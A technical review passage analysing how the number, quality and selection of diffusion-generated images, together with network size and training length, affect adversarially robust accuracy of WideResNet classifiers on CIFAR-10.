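The 1,600-epoch comparison uses the same network, batch size and ratio for all three pools, so the large gain from 5 to 20 million images is fairly reliable. Comparing it with the 400-epoch results is harder because, between the two, the batch size goes from 512 to 2,048 and the ratio from 0.3 to 0.2. The batch size is a bigger concern than the ratio, which shifts accuracy on the 5-million pool by at most 0.2 points at any of the three settings.

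At a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer weight updates. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, batches of 512 give 64.27 percent and batches of 2,048 give 63.69 percent, even though the second run has a slightly better ratio. The second run makes a quarter as many updates and is probably undertrained. The epoch series starts from that run, so its starting point is unusually low. Training for 1,600 epochs adds 3.45 points over that run, but 2.87 points over the run with batches of 512.

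A separate experiment on batch size appears to contradict this. Wang and colleagues trained on 5 million images with five batch sizes and found that larger was better throughout:

| Batch size | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 128 | 63.90 |
| 256 | 64.72 |
| 512 | 65.21 |
| 1,024 | 65.29 |
| 2,048 | 65.50 |

The unexplained 65.21 percent is one of these results, and it looks too high for the stated 400 epochs. The result for batches of 2,048 also looks too high, because it is 1.81 points above the first run of the epoch series, even though that run has a larger pool.

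The batch-size results fit the other results much better if the runs actually lasted 800 epochs. With 5 million images and batches of 1,024, an 800-epoch run reached 65.40 or 65.53 percent, depending on the ratio, close to the 65.29 in the table. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, an 800-epoch run reached 65.66 percent, close to 65.50. Wang and colleagues also trained a larger network for 800 epochs with batches of 512 and 5 million images. If this guess is right, the contradiction goes away, because larger batches would reduce accuracy in a short run, which already has few updates, and help slightly in a longer one. Until someone confirms the length, it is safer not to combine the batch-size results with the others.

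The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also interacts with batch size. A common rule raises it in proportion to the batch size. Wang and colleagues kept the initial rate at 0.2 for every batch size, and they acknowledge that the best batch size might change under that rule. A hyperparameter search by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that a rate of 0.2 was reasonable for long runs. The search favoured batches of 1,024 and a rate of 0.3 for training on up to 10 million images, batches of 2,048 and a rate of 0.2 for larger sets up to 200 million, and a rate of 0.1 for 300 million. In those runs the network saw each generated image about once, so the number of images also measures the length of training. Runs of 400 to 2,400 epochs process 20 to 120 million images, which is within the range where the search favoured a rate of 0.2.

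Training length also changes the learning-rate schedule, which follows a cycle that spans the whole run and ends with a gradual decay. At epoch 400, a 400-epoch run has finished its decay, while a 2,400-epoch run still has most of its schedule ahead. The accuracy of a long run at epoch 400 therefore doesn't show what a 400-epoch run would achieve, so each row of the epoch series needs its own training run. The final network is an average of recent weights, with a decay of 0.995. If the code updates this average after every batch, it covers roughly the last 200 updates, or two epochs with batches of 512 and eight with batches of 2,048.

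Wang and colleagues estimated the noise only from 400-epoch runs, and it may differ at 1,600 epochs. The 0.80-point difference between 5 and 20 million images would still exceed the noise if the noise were twice as high. The 0.03-point difference between 20 and 50 million is consistent with no gain or with a gain of a few tenths of a point.

The longest WRN-28-10 run that Wang and colleagues report with 50 million images stops at 1,600 epochs, which leaves about 14 million of the images unseen. With 20 million images, they continued to 2,400 epochs and gained 0.17 points. Nobody appears to have trained on the larger pool for 2,400 epochs, which could help show whether it gives better results than the smaller one.

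## How network depth and width change the gain from more images

Wang and colleagues suggest that a WRN-28-10 may have too little capacity to use the largest pools of generated images. Capacity is the range of functions a network can fit, and researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters. If so, a larger network should gain more than a WRN-28-10 from the same increase in images. A larger network that is better by the same margin at every pool size would not support this explanation.

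They also observe that accuracy on the training images falls as the pool grows, as expected if the network lacks the capacity to fit more images. But a larger pool also means that each image is repeated fewer times, and an image seen only once is harder for any network to memorise. The fall in training accuracy is therefore consistent with either explanation.

### WRN-28-10 against WRN-70-16

Wang and colleagues trained both networks with small and large pools. The number of weight updates in the table is calculated from the epochs and batch sizes.

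| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | Weight updates | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 512 | 39,000 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 5 million | 800 | 1,024 | 39,000 | 91.87 | 65.53 |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 1,600 | 2,048 | 39,000 | 92.27 | 67.17 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 512 | 39,000 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
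| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 800 | 512 | 78,000 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | 98,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

From 1 million to 50 million images, the smaller network gains 3.82 points and the larger one 5.15. The 1.33-point difference is well outside the noise, since the difference between two gains has a standard deviation of about 0.24 if each run varies by 0.12 points. Most of it appears after 5 million images. From 1 to 5 million, the networks gain nearly the same amount, 2.18 and 2.38 points, but from 5 to 50 million they gain 1.64 and 2.77. This pattern would appear if the smaller network were running out of capacity.

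The two networks' training schedules also differ here. The WRN-28-10 gets the same 39,000 updates in every row, while the WRN-70-16 gets two and then two and a half times as many, and its last run is also 400 epochs longer. Extra training helps the smaller network little by then, since going from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs on the 20-million pool added only 0.17 points, but it could help a larger network much more. The WRN-70-16 clearly gains more from extra images and extra training together, but these runs don't show how much of the advantage comes from the images.

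The WRN-28-10's gain can be split between more images and longer training because Wang and colleagues also trained that network on 50 million images for only 400 epochs. They report no such run for the WRN-70-16. Training a WRN-70-16 on 5 million images for 2,000 epochs, with batches of 1,024, would greatly help to separate the two effects. If that network scored close to 70 percent, most of the late gain would be due to training length.

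This run is probably missing because it would take so much compute. One epoch of the larger network takes 9.93 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so 2,000 epochs would take almost two weeks, or about 2,650 GPU-hours. The longest WRN-28-10 run on 50 million images takes about 370 GPU-hours.

### The larger network does not always gain more

Three other comparisons use the same two networks. Wang and colleagues ran two of them, one against the ℓ2 threat model with a limit of 128/255 and one on CIFAR-100, both with the same epochs and batch sizes as above. Gowal and colleagues ran the third, using DDPM images.

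| Comparison | WRN-28-10 (%) | Gain | WRN-70-16 (%) | Gain | Extra gain of the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, EDM, 1 to 50 million | 63.35 → 67.17 | 3.82 | 65.54 → 70.69 | 5.15 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, EDM, 1 to 50 million | 35.65 → 38.83 | 3.18 | 38.69 → 42.67 | 3.98 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, EDM, 1 to 50 million | 79.98 → 83.63 | 3.65 | 81.16 → 84.86 | 3.70 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, DDPM, 1 to 100 million | 60.73 → 63.38 | 2.65 | 63.58 → 66.10 | 2.52 | −0.13 |

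Against the ℓ2 threat, both networks gain the same, even though the larger one again had more updates and more epochs. There is less error left to remove here, which might hide a difference. As a share of the remaining errors, the gain is 18 percent for the smaller network and 20 percent for the larger, a narrower lead than the 10 and 15 percent for the ℓ∞ threat. The ℓ∞ attack is harder to resist, so the networks may run out of capacity sooner there.

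The DDPM result is a more serious problem for the capacity explanation. Gowal and colleagues trained both networks for 2,000 epochs on the 100 million images. With training length equal, the larger network gained no more than the smaller one. The first million images also helped both networks about equally, by 6.29 and 6.44 points.

Only the smallest network tested, a ResNet-18, gains noticeably less from generated images. It goes from 50.64 percent without them to 58.50 percent with 100 million, a gain of 7.86 points, compared with 8.94 and 8.96 for the two WideResNets. Even so, that final score exceeds the 57.14 percent that a WRN-70-16 reaches on real images alone.

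### Why the two papers disagree

The simplest explanation for the larger network's extra gain is that it trained longer. The extra gain appears where the larger network trained for more epochs than the smaller one and disappears where both trained for the same number. The ℓ2 result counts against this explanation, because the difference in epochs was the same there but the larger network showed no extra gain.

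Label errors may also contribute. The EDM images came with their class, while an ordinary classifier labelled the DDPM images, and wrong labels seem to hurt large networks more. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their labelling classifier with one that was only 74.47 percent accurate, the WRN-28-10 lost 2.58 points and the WRN-70-16 lost 3.75. A network with more capacity can learn more of the mistakes. The usual labelling classifier is far more accurate, so its errors would do much less harm, but they would still limit the larger network's gain in the DDPM comparison and not in the EDM one.

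The starting points may also be unreliable. With 1 million images, the WRN-70-16 leads by 2.19 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments and by 2.85 in Gowal and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' table of earlier results contains two more pairs with 1 million DDPM images, where the lead is 2.23 points under a 2022 recipe by Pang and others and 3.47 under the CutMix recipe of Rebuffi and others. The recipe alone can therefore change the lead by 1.24 points at a fixed pool size, nearly as much as the extra gain of 1.33. With a different starting recipe, the extra gain could have been close to zero.

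The four comparisons support a weaker claim than the one Wang and colleagues make. A WRN-70-16 beats a WRN-28-10 by one to four points at every pool size. It may also gain somewhat more from additional images, but that is much less well established.

### An experiment on capacity and coverage

Gowal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect capacity to matter. They derive sufficient conditions for a network trained on generated images to match one trained on unlimited real images. If the network has limited capacity, it is sufficient that the labels are accurate and the generator reproduces the true distribution of images. The generator can be much worse if capacity is unlimited, but it must still be able to produce something close to every realistic image, however rarely (a requirement called coverage), and must not produce images that already fool the labelling classifier.

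Roughly, a small network has to divide its capacity among all the training images, so if most of them are unrealistic, it uses most of its capacity on those. A large network can learn the unrealistic images and still have capacity left for the rare realistic ones.

To test this, they needed a "true" distribution from which they could draw as many images as they liked. They used the output of BigGAN, an image generator from before the diffusion models, and tested every network on 10,000 BigGAN images that it had not seen. The training images were a mixture:

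- 99 percent came from a very crude generator, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each CIFAR-10 class and produces coloured blurs.
- 1 percent came from BigGAN. Gowal and colleagues first left out all ten classes of BigGAN images and then added them one at a time, so that coverage grew while the share of blurs stayed the same.

Robust accuracy rose with coverage, but much less for the smaller networks. With all ten classes included, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of the ResNet-18.

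A companion experiment kept all the classes and varied the share of blurry images instead. Network capacity mattered most when the training images were poor. As the images approached pure BigGAN output, the difference between networks shrank, and all of them came close to perfect robust accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues varied which classes the realistic images covered, not how many images there were, so the 17.37 points don't measure what a larger network gains from a larger pool. Also, no one would train on 99 percent blurs in practice. DDPM and EDM images are far closer to real photographs, so capacity should have a much smaller effect with them, as the leads of two to three and a half points suggest.

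The theory also does not fit well with the comparison between the two papers. If better images make capacity less important, the larger network should have had its advantage with DDPM images, which have worse FID, but it had its advantage with EDM images. The labelling errors described above could explain this, because the theory requires accurate labels whatever the network's capacity.

### Where small networks underfit

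Bartoldson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a capacity limit. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images. Each run used almost every image once, so a larger set also meant a longer run. They fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, the number of images and image quality.

The small networks did worse than predicted on the large training sets. Bartoldson and colleagues point to the smallest, a WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters, whose loss stays above the fitted curve as the number of images grows. They call this underfitting, meaning that the network can't fit the training data well enough to benefit from more of it.

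Bartoldson and colleagues left these runs out of their main fits. They excluded a run if the network had fewer than 100 million parameters, the set had more than 10 million images, and the FID was below 10. This removed 12 of the 40 runs on the image set that determines most of the constants (four small networks on three large sets). They wanted a formula for networks that do not have far too much data for their size, because researchers in this field tend to train large networks on relatively few images.

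The formulas add one term for network size to another for the number of images, so they assume that a given increase in images lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the network's size. The excluded runs are the ones that contradict this assumption. It seems to work well for the networks with 122 to 316 million parameters.

When Bartoldson and colleagues put the excluded runs back into one of the formulas, its constants barely changed. The exponent for network size went from 0.24 to 0.25, and the exponent for the number of images stayed at 0.23. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the exclusions didn't matter, because their fitting method limits the influence of points far from the curve. Some of the underfitting may also come from the training settings, since they used larger batches and a lower learning rate above 10 million images for both small and large networks.

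The WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, falls in the excluded region when it trains on more than 10 million images, which is consistent with its lack of improvement between 20 and 50 million. But it still gained 0.80 points between 5 and 20 million images at 1,600 epochs, so 10 million is not a hard limit for a network of this size.

A larger exception from the same paper is a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59 percent under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used their formulas to choose this size for the amount of compute that Wang and colleagues had used for their record. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times images processed, so the smaller network could process about 340 million images with the compute that the WRN-70-16 needed for 100 million. It beat the WRN-70-16 by 0.9 points with less than a third of the parameters. Its training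 images were also slightly better, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it does show that a network with fewer than 100 million parameters can make use of a very large set.

### Depth or width?

A WRN-70-16 has 2.5 times as many layers as a WRN-28-10 and is 1.6 times as wide, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of depth and width. Most of the evidence on their separate effects comes from training without large sets of generated images.

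The evidence mostly favours deeper networks over wider ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied depth and width on CIFAR-10 and found that deeper networks can be more robust than wider ones with the same number of parameters. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained more than 1,200 networks and reached a similar conclusion for networks with equal compute per image. The best ratio of depth to width was 7:3, with depth counted in blocks of layers per stage and width as the multiplier in the network's name. A WRN-28-10 has a ratio of 4:10 and a WRN-70-16 has 11:16, so both are much wider for their depth than the best ratio. WideResNets reshaped to that ratio gained about 2 points of robust accuracy with about half the parameters.

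In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar rule on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They describe a network's shape by its width-depth (WD) ratio, which is the number of channels in a stage divided by its number of blocks, averaged over every stage except the last. They leave out the last stage because shrinking it improves robustness.

A WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage, with 160 channels in the first stage and 320 in the second, so its width-to-depth ratio is the average of 160/4 and 320/4, which is 60. Among randomly chosen networks, the most robust tenth had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, while a standard ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32.

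The ratios below are calculated from the standard WideResNet layout. Each accuracy is the highest that Wang and colleagues or Bartoldson and colleagues report for that network.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Blocks per stage | Width multiplier | WD ratio | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 60 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 11 | 16 | 35 | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 71.59 |
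| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 15 | 16 | 26 | 73.71 |

The WRN-82-8 comes closest to the recommended range, which may partly explain why it does so well for its size. This evidence is weak, because the networks trained on different numbers of images and Peng and colleagues derived the range from ImageNet networks with about 26 million parameters.

Depth also has a limit. *RobArch* (2023) recommends deepening a network of fixed size only until training becomes unstable. Of its two best designs, the deeper one was 0.10 points better against weak attacks but 0.49 points worse against attacks of 8/255. This instability, called catastrophic overfitting, is a known side effect of fast training methods that use a single attack step, so it may matter less for the ten-step training common on CIFAR-10.

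None of this shows whether a deeper network gains more from additional images. Gowal and colleagues ran the closest test on ImageNet, with 5 million DDPM images and attacks of up to 4/255. They compared a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers and the same width in each stage. After 200 epochs, the generated images added 0.86 points to the deeper network and 0.18 to the shallower one. This favours depth, but the ResNet-152 gained 2.27 points in a 100-epoch run, so training length changed the gain more than depth did.

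Peng and colleagues also tested a modified WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, changing its first layers, activation functions and block design as well as its depth and width. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 65.02 to 66.33 percent. The starting figure is close to Wang and colleagues' 65.54 percent, which suggests that this comparison used about 1 million generated images. The improvement was smaller at the scale of the 70.69 percent record, where Bartoldson and colleagues give 71.07 percent for the modified architecture. If the two comparisons are otherwise alike, the advantage of the better design shrank from 1.31 to 0.38 points as images and training increased, and a better architecture and a larger pool of generated images would partly substitute for each other.

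Bartoldson and colleagues have runs that could separate the effect of depth from that of width. Three of their eight networks have a width multiplier of 12, with 28, 58 and 82 layers. Two others also have 82 layers, but with multipliers of 4 and 16. They trained all five on sets of 5 to 100 million images. Their published formulas describe each network only by its number of parameters, so they do not show whether the deeper or the wider networks gained more as the sets grew.

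## What image quality and redundancy do to the value of extra samples

All the images in a pool come from one generator, and no generator reproduces the distribution of real photographs exactly. A generator may rarely produce a frog seen from below, or may blur fine texture. A larger pool is a more accurate sample of the generator's output, including its faults. Training a bigger network on the images, or training for longer, doesn't remove those faults.

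### Sampling error and the wrong distribution

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, derived this limit for adversarially trained linear and logistic regression. At the best robust model, the gradient of the adversarial loss averages zero over real data. Over the generator's data it averages some other value b, which is zero if the generator is perfect. For a model with a single parameter, and with generated examples making up a fixed share s of the loss, their expression for the squared error reduces to

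$$s^2 b^2 \;+\; (1-s)^2\,\frac{V_1}{n_1} \;+\; s^2\,\frac{V_2}{n_2}$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real and generated examples, and V₁ and V₂ measure how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. Only the last term depends on n₂. It halves each time n₂ doubles, so each doubling removes half as much error as the one before. The first term, which comes from the generated images having the wrong distribution, stays the same however many images the generator produces.

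The training batches described earlier have a fixed original-to-generated ratio, with s set to 0.7 or 0.8. Xing and colleagues prove that if s is held at the best value for a smaller pool, enlarging the pool always lowers the risk. The formula also implies that the best share of generated images rises as the pool grows or the generator improves, which fits the experiments. With very crude generated images, Gowal and colleagues got the best results from batches that were 80 percent real. With EDM images, Wang and colleagues found that the best real share was much lower, and it fell further once the pool exceeded 1 million.

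If every example counts equally instead, a large number of poor images can outweigh the real ones. Xing and colleagues tested this with a classifier for airplanes and cars, trained on 1,000 labelled photographs. To imitate the output of a mediocre generator, they added unlabelled photographs, half showing airplanes or cars and half showing other things. Adversarial accuracy was 78.5 percent with 200 additions, 76.1 percent with 2,000 and 86.2 percent with 18,000. When an algorithm adjusted the weight of the additions during training, accuracy was 78.7, 79.4 and 87.7 percent. The unweighted dip at 2,000 is barely larger than the standard error, but weighting clearly helped at 4,000 and 18,000.

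The theory explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts specific values. It covers models far simpler than a WideResNet, and it mostly assumes that the generator was not trained on the classifier's training images, whereas DDPM and EDM were. Xing's later *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* extends the analysis to two-layer networks.

### The sufficient conditions

Gowal and colleagues expect generated images to replace unlimited real ones under four conditions, which came up earlier in connection with network size. To state them exactly, let μ be the probability distribution of real images, μ̂ the generator's distribution, and X the set of all realistic images.

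- **Accurate labels.** The ordinary classifier that labels the generated images is right on every image in X.
- **Matching distribution.** μ(W) = μ̂(W) for every measurable subset W of X.
- **No adversarial samples.** The generator never produces an image that lies within the attacker's reach of a realistic image but gets a different label from the labelling classifier.
- **Coverage.** μ̂(W) > 0 for every open subset W of X, so the generator can produce something close to any realistic image.

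If the network has limited capacity, accurate labels and a matching distribution are sufficient because training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones. If capacity is unlimited, the labels must still be accurate, but the distributions don't have to match as long as the generated images cover all realistic images and include no adversarial samples. Labels then don't conflict within the attacker's reach, so the network can reduce its loss on generated images to zero. Its loss on real images is then also zero because the generated images cover them.

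A larger pool of generated images does not make the labels more accurate, because the labelling classifier makes the same mistakes on new images of the same kind. In the analysis by Xing and colleagues, label error is largest when the pool is infinite, since almost every label then comes from the classifier. A larger pool reduces sampling error but does not otherwise help match the distribution of real images.

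The number of images matters for coverage. Suppose the generator produces one kind of image once in a million draws on average. A pool of 1 million has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and a pool of 5 million has less than a 1 percent chance. If the generator never produces that kind of image, no pool will contain it. An earlier version of the conditions, by Rebuffi and colleagues, requires real images to appear "with enough frequency", which suits a finite pool better than requiring only a probability above zero.

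The conditions are meant to explain an odd result from Gowal and colleagues, who raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44 to 55.37 percent by adding a million of the Gaussian blurs described earlier to the real images. Coverage alone is a weak explanation for the gain. A Gaussian formally satisfies coverage because it gives every region of image space some probability, but a million samples will almost certainly include no realistic photograph. The bias-variance argument of Xing and colleagues seems more plausible here, since a limited number of poor images can reduce variance by more than they add in bias.

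### Five generators

Gowal and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 with 1 million images from each of five generators. They measured FID and also estimated coverage by finding the nearest test photograph to each of 10,000 generated images and counting the different test photographs this produced. By this measure, 10,000 real training images cover 52 percent of the test set.

| Generator | FID | Test photographs covered (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
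|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 12.24 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.76 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.29 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.10 | 60.73 |

The pool size is the same in every row, but the gain over real images alone ranges from 0.93 to 6.29 points. FID predicts this gain imperfectly. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its gain is 2.56 points smaller, and BigGAN has a much better FID than the Gaussian but almost the same gain. Coverage ranks all five models in the order of their gains, though StyleGAN2 and DDPM have very similar coverage.

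### Testing on generated images

A network can do badly on real test images because it trained on too few generated images or because those images came from the wrong distribution. To tell these causes apart, Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on between 1,000 and 1 million generated images, with no real ones, and tested each network on both the CIFAR-10 test set and 10,000 new images from the same generator. More training images generally improved robustness, whether they came from DDPM or BigGAN.

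| Training set | Robust accuracy on new generated images (%) | On CIFAR-10 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million DDPM images | 64.17 | 58.43 | 5.74 |
| 1 million BigGAN images | 94.95 | 43.34 | 51.61 |

A network trained on too few generated images should also do badly on new images from the same generator. The network trained on BigGAN images misclassifies only 5 percent of new ones, so a larger pool can improve its accuracy on BigGAN images only slightly. Nearly all of its error on CIFAR-10 comes from the difference between the BigGAN and CIFAR-10 distributions.

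The DDPM network misclassifies 36 percent of new DDPM images, and its accuracy is only 5.74 points lower on real ones, so the generator is not its main problem. The main cause could be too few images, too little training, too small a network, or the difficulty of classifying the images robustly. Larger pools of images and longer training runs therefore still had plenty of room to help.

The difference between the two test results does not reflect a lack of realism alone, because the tests may also differ in difficulty. BigGAN images are easier to classify robustly, possibly because they vary so little, and this widens the difference.

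EDM images are nearly as useful as real ones, at least in small numbers. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024), Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on 50,000 EDM images alone and reached 53.32 percent, compared with 54.19 percent for the 50,000 real photographs. With 100,000 EDM images it reached 56.34 percent, which is higher than the result for the real photographs.

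### What better images are worth in numbers

The best-known estimate of how far image quality can substitute for quantity comes from comparing two WRN-28-10 networks. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35 percent robust accuracy with 1 million EDM images and 400 epochs, while Gowal and colleagues needed 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38 percent. The EDM network was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 91.12 percent compared with 87.50 percent.

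One EDM image appears to replace 100 DDPM images, but the ratio depends on which images are counted. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million EDM images and selected 1 million of them, so the ratio of images generated is 20 to 1. The DDPM run processed 100 million images in training, including real ones, and the EDM run processed 20 million, a ratio of 5 to 1.

The recipes also differed, and four results with 1 million images show roughly how much that matters. The second row uses an older diffusion model with EDM's sampling method. Wang and colleagues trained the classifiers in the last three rows.

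| Source of the 1 million images | FID | Source of the labels | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.15 | classifier | 60.73 |
| Older model, EDM sampler | 2.98 | classifier | 61.46 |
| EDM without class input | 1.96 | classifier | 62.45 |
| EDM with class input | 1.82 | requested class | 63.35 |

The first two sets have nearly the same FID, so most of the 0.73-point difference between them probably comes from the training recipe and the selection of images. Label smoothing, which makes the target labels slightly less certain, added 0.52 points in a separate test. The better diffusion model adds about 1 point, and giving it the class as an input adds another 0.9. By this rough estimate, better images and labels account for a little over 70 percent of the 2.62-point improvement.

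Varying the number of sampling steps gives a cleaner comparison. A diffusion model that removes noise in fewer steps runs faster but produces worse images. Wang and colleagues generated sets with 5 to 40 steps, selected 1 million images each time, and kept the training settings the same.

| Sampling steps | Hours to generate 5 million images | FID, with class input | Robust accuracy (%) | FID, without class input | Robust accuracy (%) |
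|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 35.54 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.48 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 61.92 |
| 15 | 8.1 | 1.85 | 63.24 | 2.00 | 62.31 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 1.82 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 1.86 | 63.25 | 1.99 | 62.33 |
| 40 | 22.0 | 1.88 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 62.24 |

(The hours are for the model with class input, on four A100 GPUs.)

Going from 5 to 20 steps raises accuracy by 5.57 points, and 5.03 of those points come from going from 5 to 10. These results can be compared with the pool-size series, which used the same network, batch size and number of epochs. A million images with an FID of 35.54 give lower accuracy than 100,000 images generated with 20 steps, which gave 58.85 percent. A million images with an FID of 2.48 give about the same accuracy as 500,000 images generated with 20 steps, which gave 62.76 percent.

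At that point, improving quality and adding images take about the same generation time, since ten-step images take half as long to generate as twenty-step ones. With larger pools, improving quality becomes the better use of that time. Doubling the pool from 5 to 10 million images added only 0.14 points at 400 epochs, while doubling the steps from 10 to 20 added 0.54 points with 1 million images. Nobody appears to have measured the gain from extra steps on a larger pool, where it could be different.

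Differences in FID below 2 are not very informative by themselves. From 15 to 40 steps, accuracy varies by 0.32 points, about as much as chance could produce between two runs. Still, the results follow the order of FID more closely than one would expect from noise alone. FID also doesn't measure label quality. The model without class input has a better FID at 20 steps than the model with class input at 10 steps, but leads to accuracy 0.36 points lower.

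### Does a generator add any information?

The generator learned only from the 50,000 training images, so its output depends only on those images and random noise. It cannot contain more information about real frogs and trucks than the training set does. Xing and colleagues accept this and ask why the generated images help anyway.

Part of Xing and colleagues' answer is that a generator can bring in assumptions that ordinary adversarial training cannot use. Suppose each input is a long row of measurements, and those far apart are almost uncorrelated. An estimator that uses this fact learns the correlations from far fewer examples than one that does not. A generator built on the better estimator then produces samples that bring this information into the classifier's training. Xing and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, the error from such a generator becomes negligible compared with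 the error from the labels.

Something similar could be true of diffusion models, whose architecture and training favour images structured like natural ones. These built-in assumptions act as a prior, a preference among possible explanations before any data comes in. This prior may be what lets the generator fill in the space between the training images. Robust overfitting suggests that a classifier trained only on the real images does not do this by itself.

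The other part concerns why robust classifiers benefit more than ordinary ones. Take linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The best ordinary model θ₀ depends only on how the output follows from the input, but Xing and colleagues show that the best robust model is

$$\theta_\epsilon = (I + \lambda_\epsilon \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0$$

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and λ grows out of the attack strength ε. The robust model relies less on directions in which the inputs vary little, because a small attack can do most damage there. To find it, one has to know Σ, and inputs can reveal Σ even without correct labels. More inputs therefore help robust training in a way that has no counterpart in ordinary training. In the ordinary case, a model trained on unlimited data with labels from an earlier model simply reproduces the earlier model.

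Generated images can therefore help despite the objection, which is much stronger as an argument about quantity. The assumptions built into a generator are fixed after training, and producing more images doesn't add to them. Once the classifier has trained on enough images to learn the generator's distribution, further images add nothing, and improvement has to come from a better generator or more real data.

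### Pruning a pool of generated images

Even before that point, many images may be redundant. Nieth and colleagues tested whether training on a selected half of a pool could work as well as training on all of it. They scored each image by how much the network's confidence in the correct class fluctuated over ten-epoch windows of adversarial training. Scoring every image this way would require training on the full pool, which the selection was meant to avoid. So they computed scores for a small set that included 100,000 generated images, and gave every other image the average score of its most similar neighbours in that set.

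They took 2 million of the unfiltered EDM images that Wang and colleagues had generated and removed half.

| Set of 1 million EDM images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered set used by Wang and colleagues | 63.35 | 79.98 |
| Random half of the 2 million | 63.13 | 80.79 |
| Half chosen by score | 62.29 | 80.89 |
| Half chosen by score, classes kept equal | 63.56 | 81.28 |

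Choosing generated images by score works slightly better than choosing them at random, provided the classes stay balanced. The advantage is 0.43 points against the usual ℓ∞ threat and 0.49 against ℓ2. Without balancing, choosing by score is 0.84 points worse than choosing at random against the ℓ∞ threat, a loss about twice as large as the gain with balancing.

Nieth and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on all 2 million images, so the experiment does not establish that the removed half was redundant. A rough estimate for that network is about 63.65 percent, based on the gain of 0.30 points per doubling between 1 and 5 million images in the pool-size series. The network trained on the balanced half scored within a tenth of a point of that estimate.

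The random half is a million unfiltered images, so it comes close to providing the comparison missing from the pool-size series. It scores 0.22 points below the filtered million, a difference that could be chance. This makes it less likely that removing the filter produced the gain from 1 to 5 million. However, the ℓ2 result suggests the opposite, because there the random half scores 0.81 points higher than the filtered million.

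Removing real photographs lowers accuracy much more than removing generated images. When Nieth and colleagues removed a random quarter of the 50,000 real photographs, ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 54.19 to 47.58 percent, and when they removed a random half, it fell to 44.93 percent. When they instead chose which photographs to remove by score, accuracy fell by only 1.61 points with a quarter removed, but with half removed it fell further than it had with random removal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, halving a pool of 1 million generated images lowered accuracy by only 0.59 points.

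### Selection in ordinary training

Two studies from 2025 examine diminishing returns and sample selection in more detail, but they train ordinary classifiers without any attack, so their numbers do not transfer to robust accuracy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, measured how many generated images it takes to replace real ones. They trained EDM on subsets of CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the classifier's accuracy:

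$$\frac{n_{\text{generated}}}{n_{\text{base}}} \approx 0.88^{\,n_{\text{base}}/5000}\left(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}}-1\right)$$

Here n_base is the number of real images at the start, and n_real is the number of additional real images to be replaced. The number of generated images needed rises exponentially with n_real. Starting from 5,000 real images, the formula gives about 6,700 generated images to replace another 5,000 real ones, about 24,000 to replace 10,000, and about 67,000 to replace 15,000.

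The formula is only a rough guide, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as an empirical fit without a theoretical basis. With 25,000 real images to start, it equates about 20,000 generated images with another 25,000 real ones, which contradicts their conclusion that generated images are always worth less than real ones.

A network trained to tell real CIFAR-10 images from EDM ones was right more than 98 percent of the time, so generated images can look convincing and still differ in distribution from real ones. The EDM images in this test had an FID of 8.33, much worse than the 1.82 of the set used for adversarial training, so the better set might be harder to tell from real images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier also produced largely overlapping features for real and EDM images, which suggests that much of the difference matters little for recognising the class.

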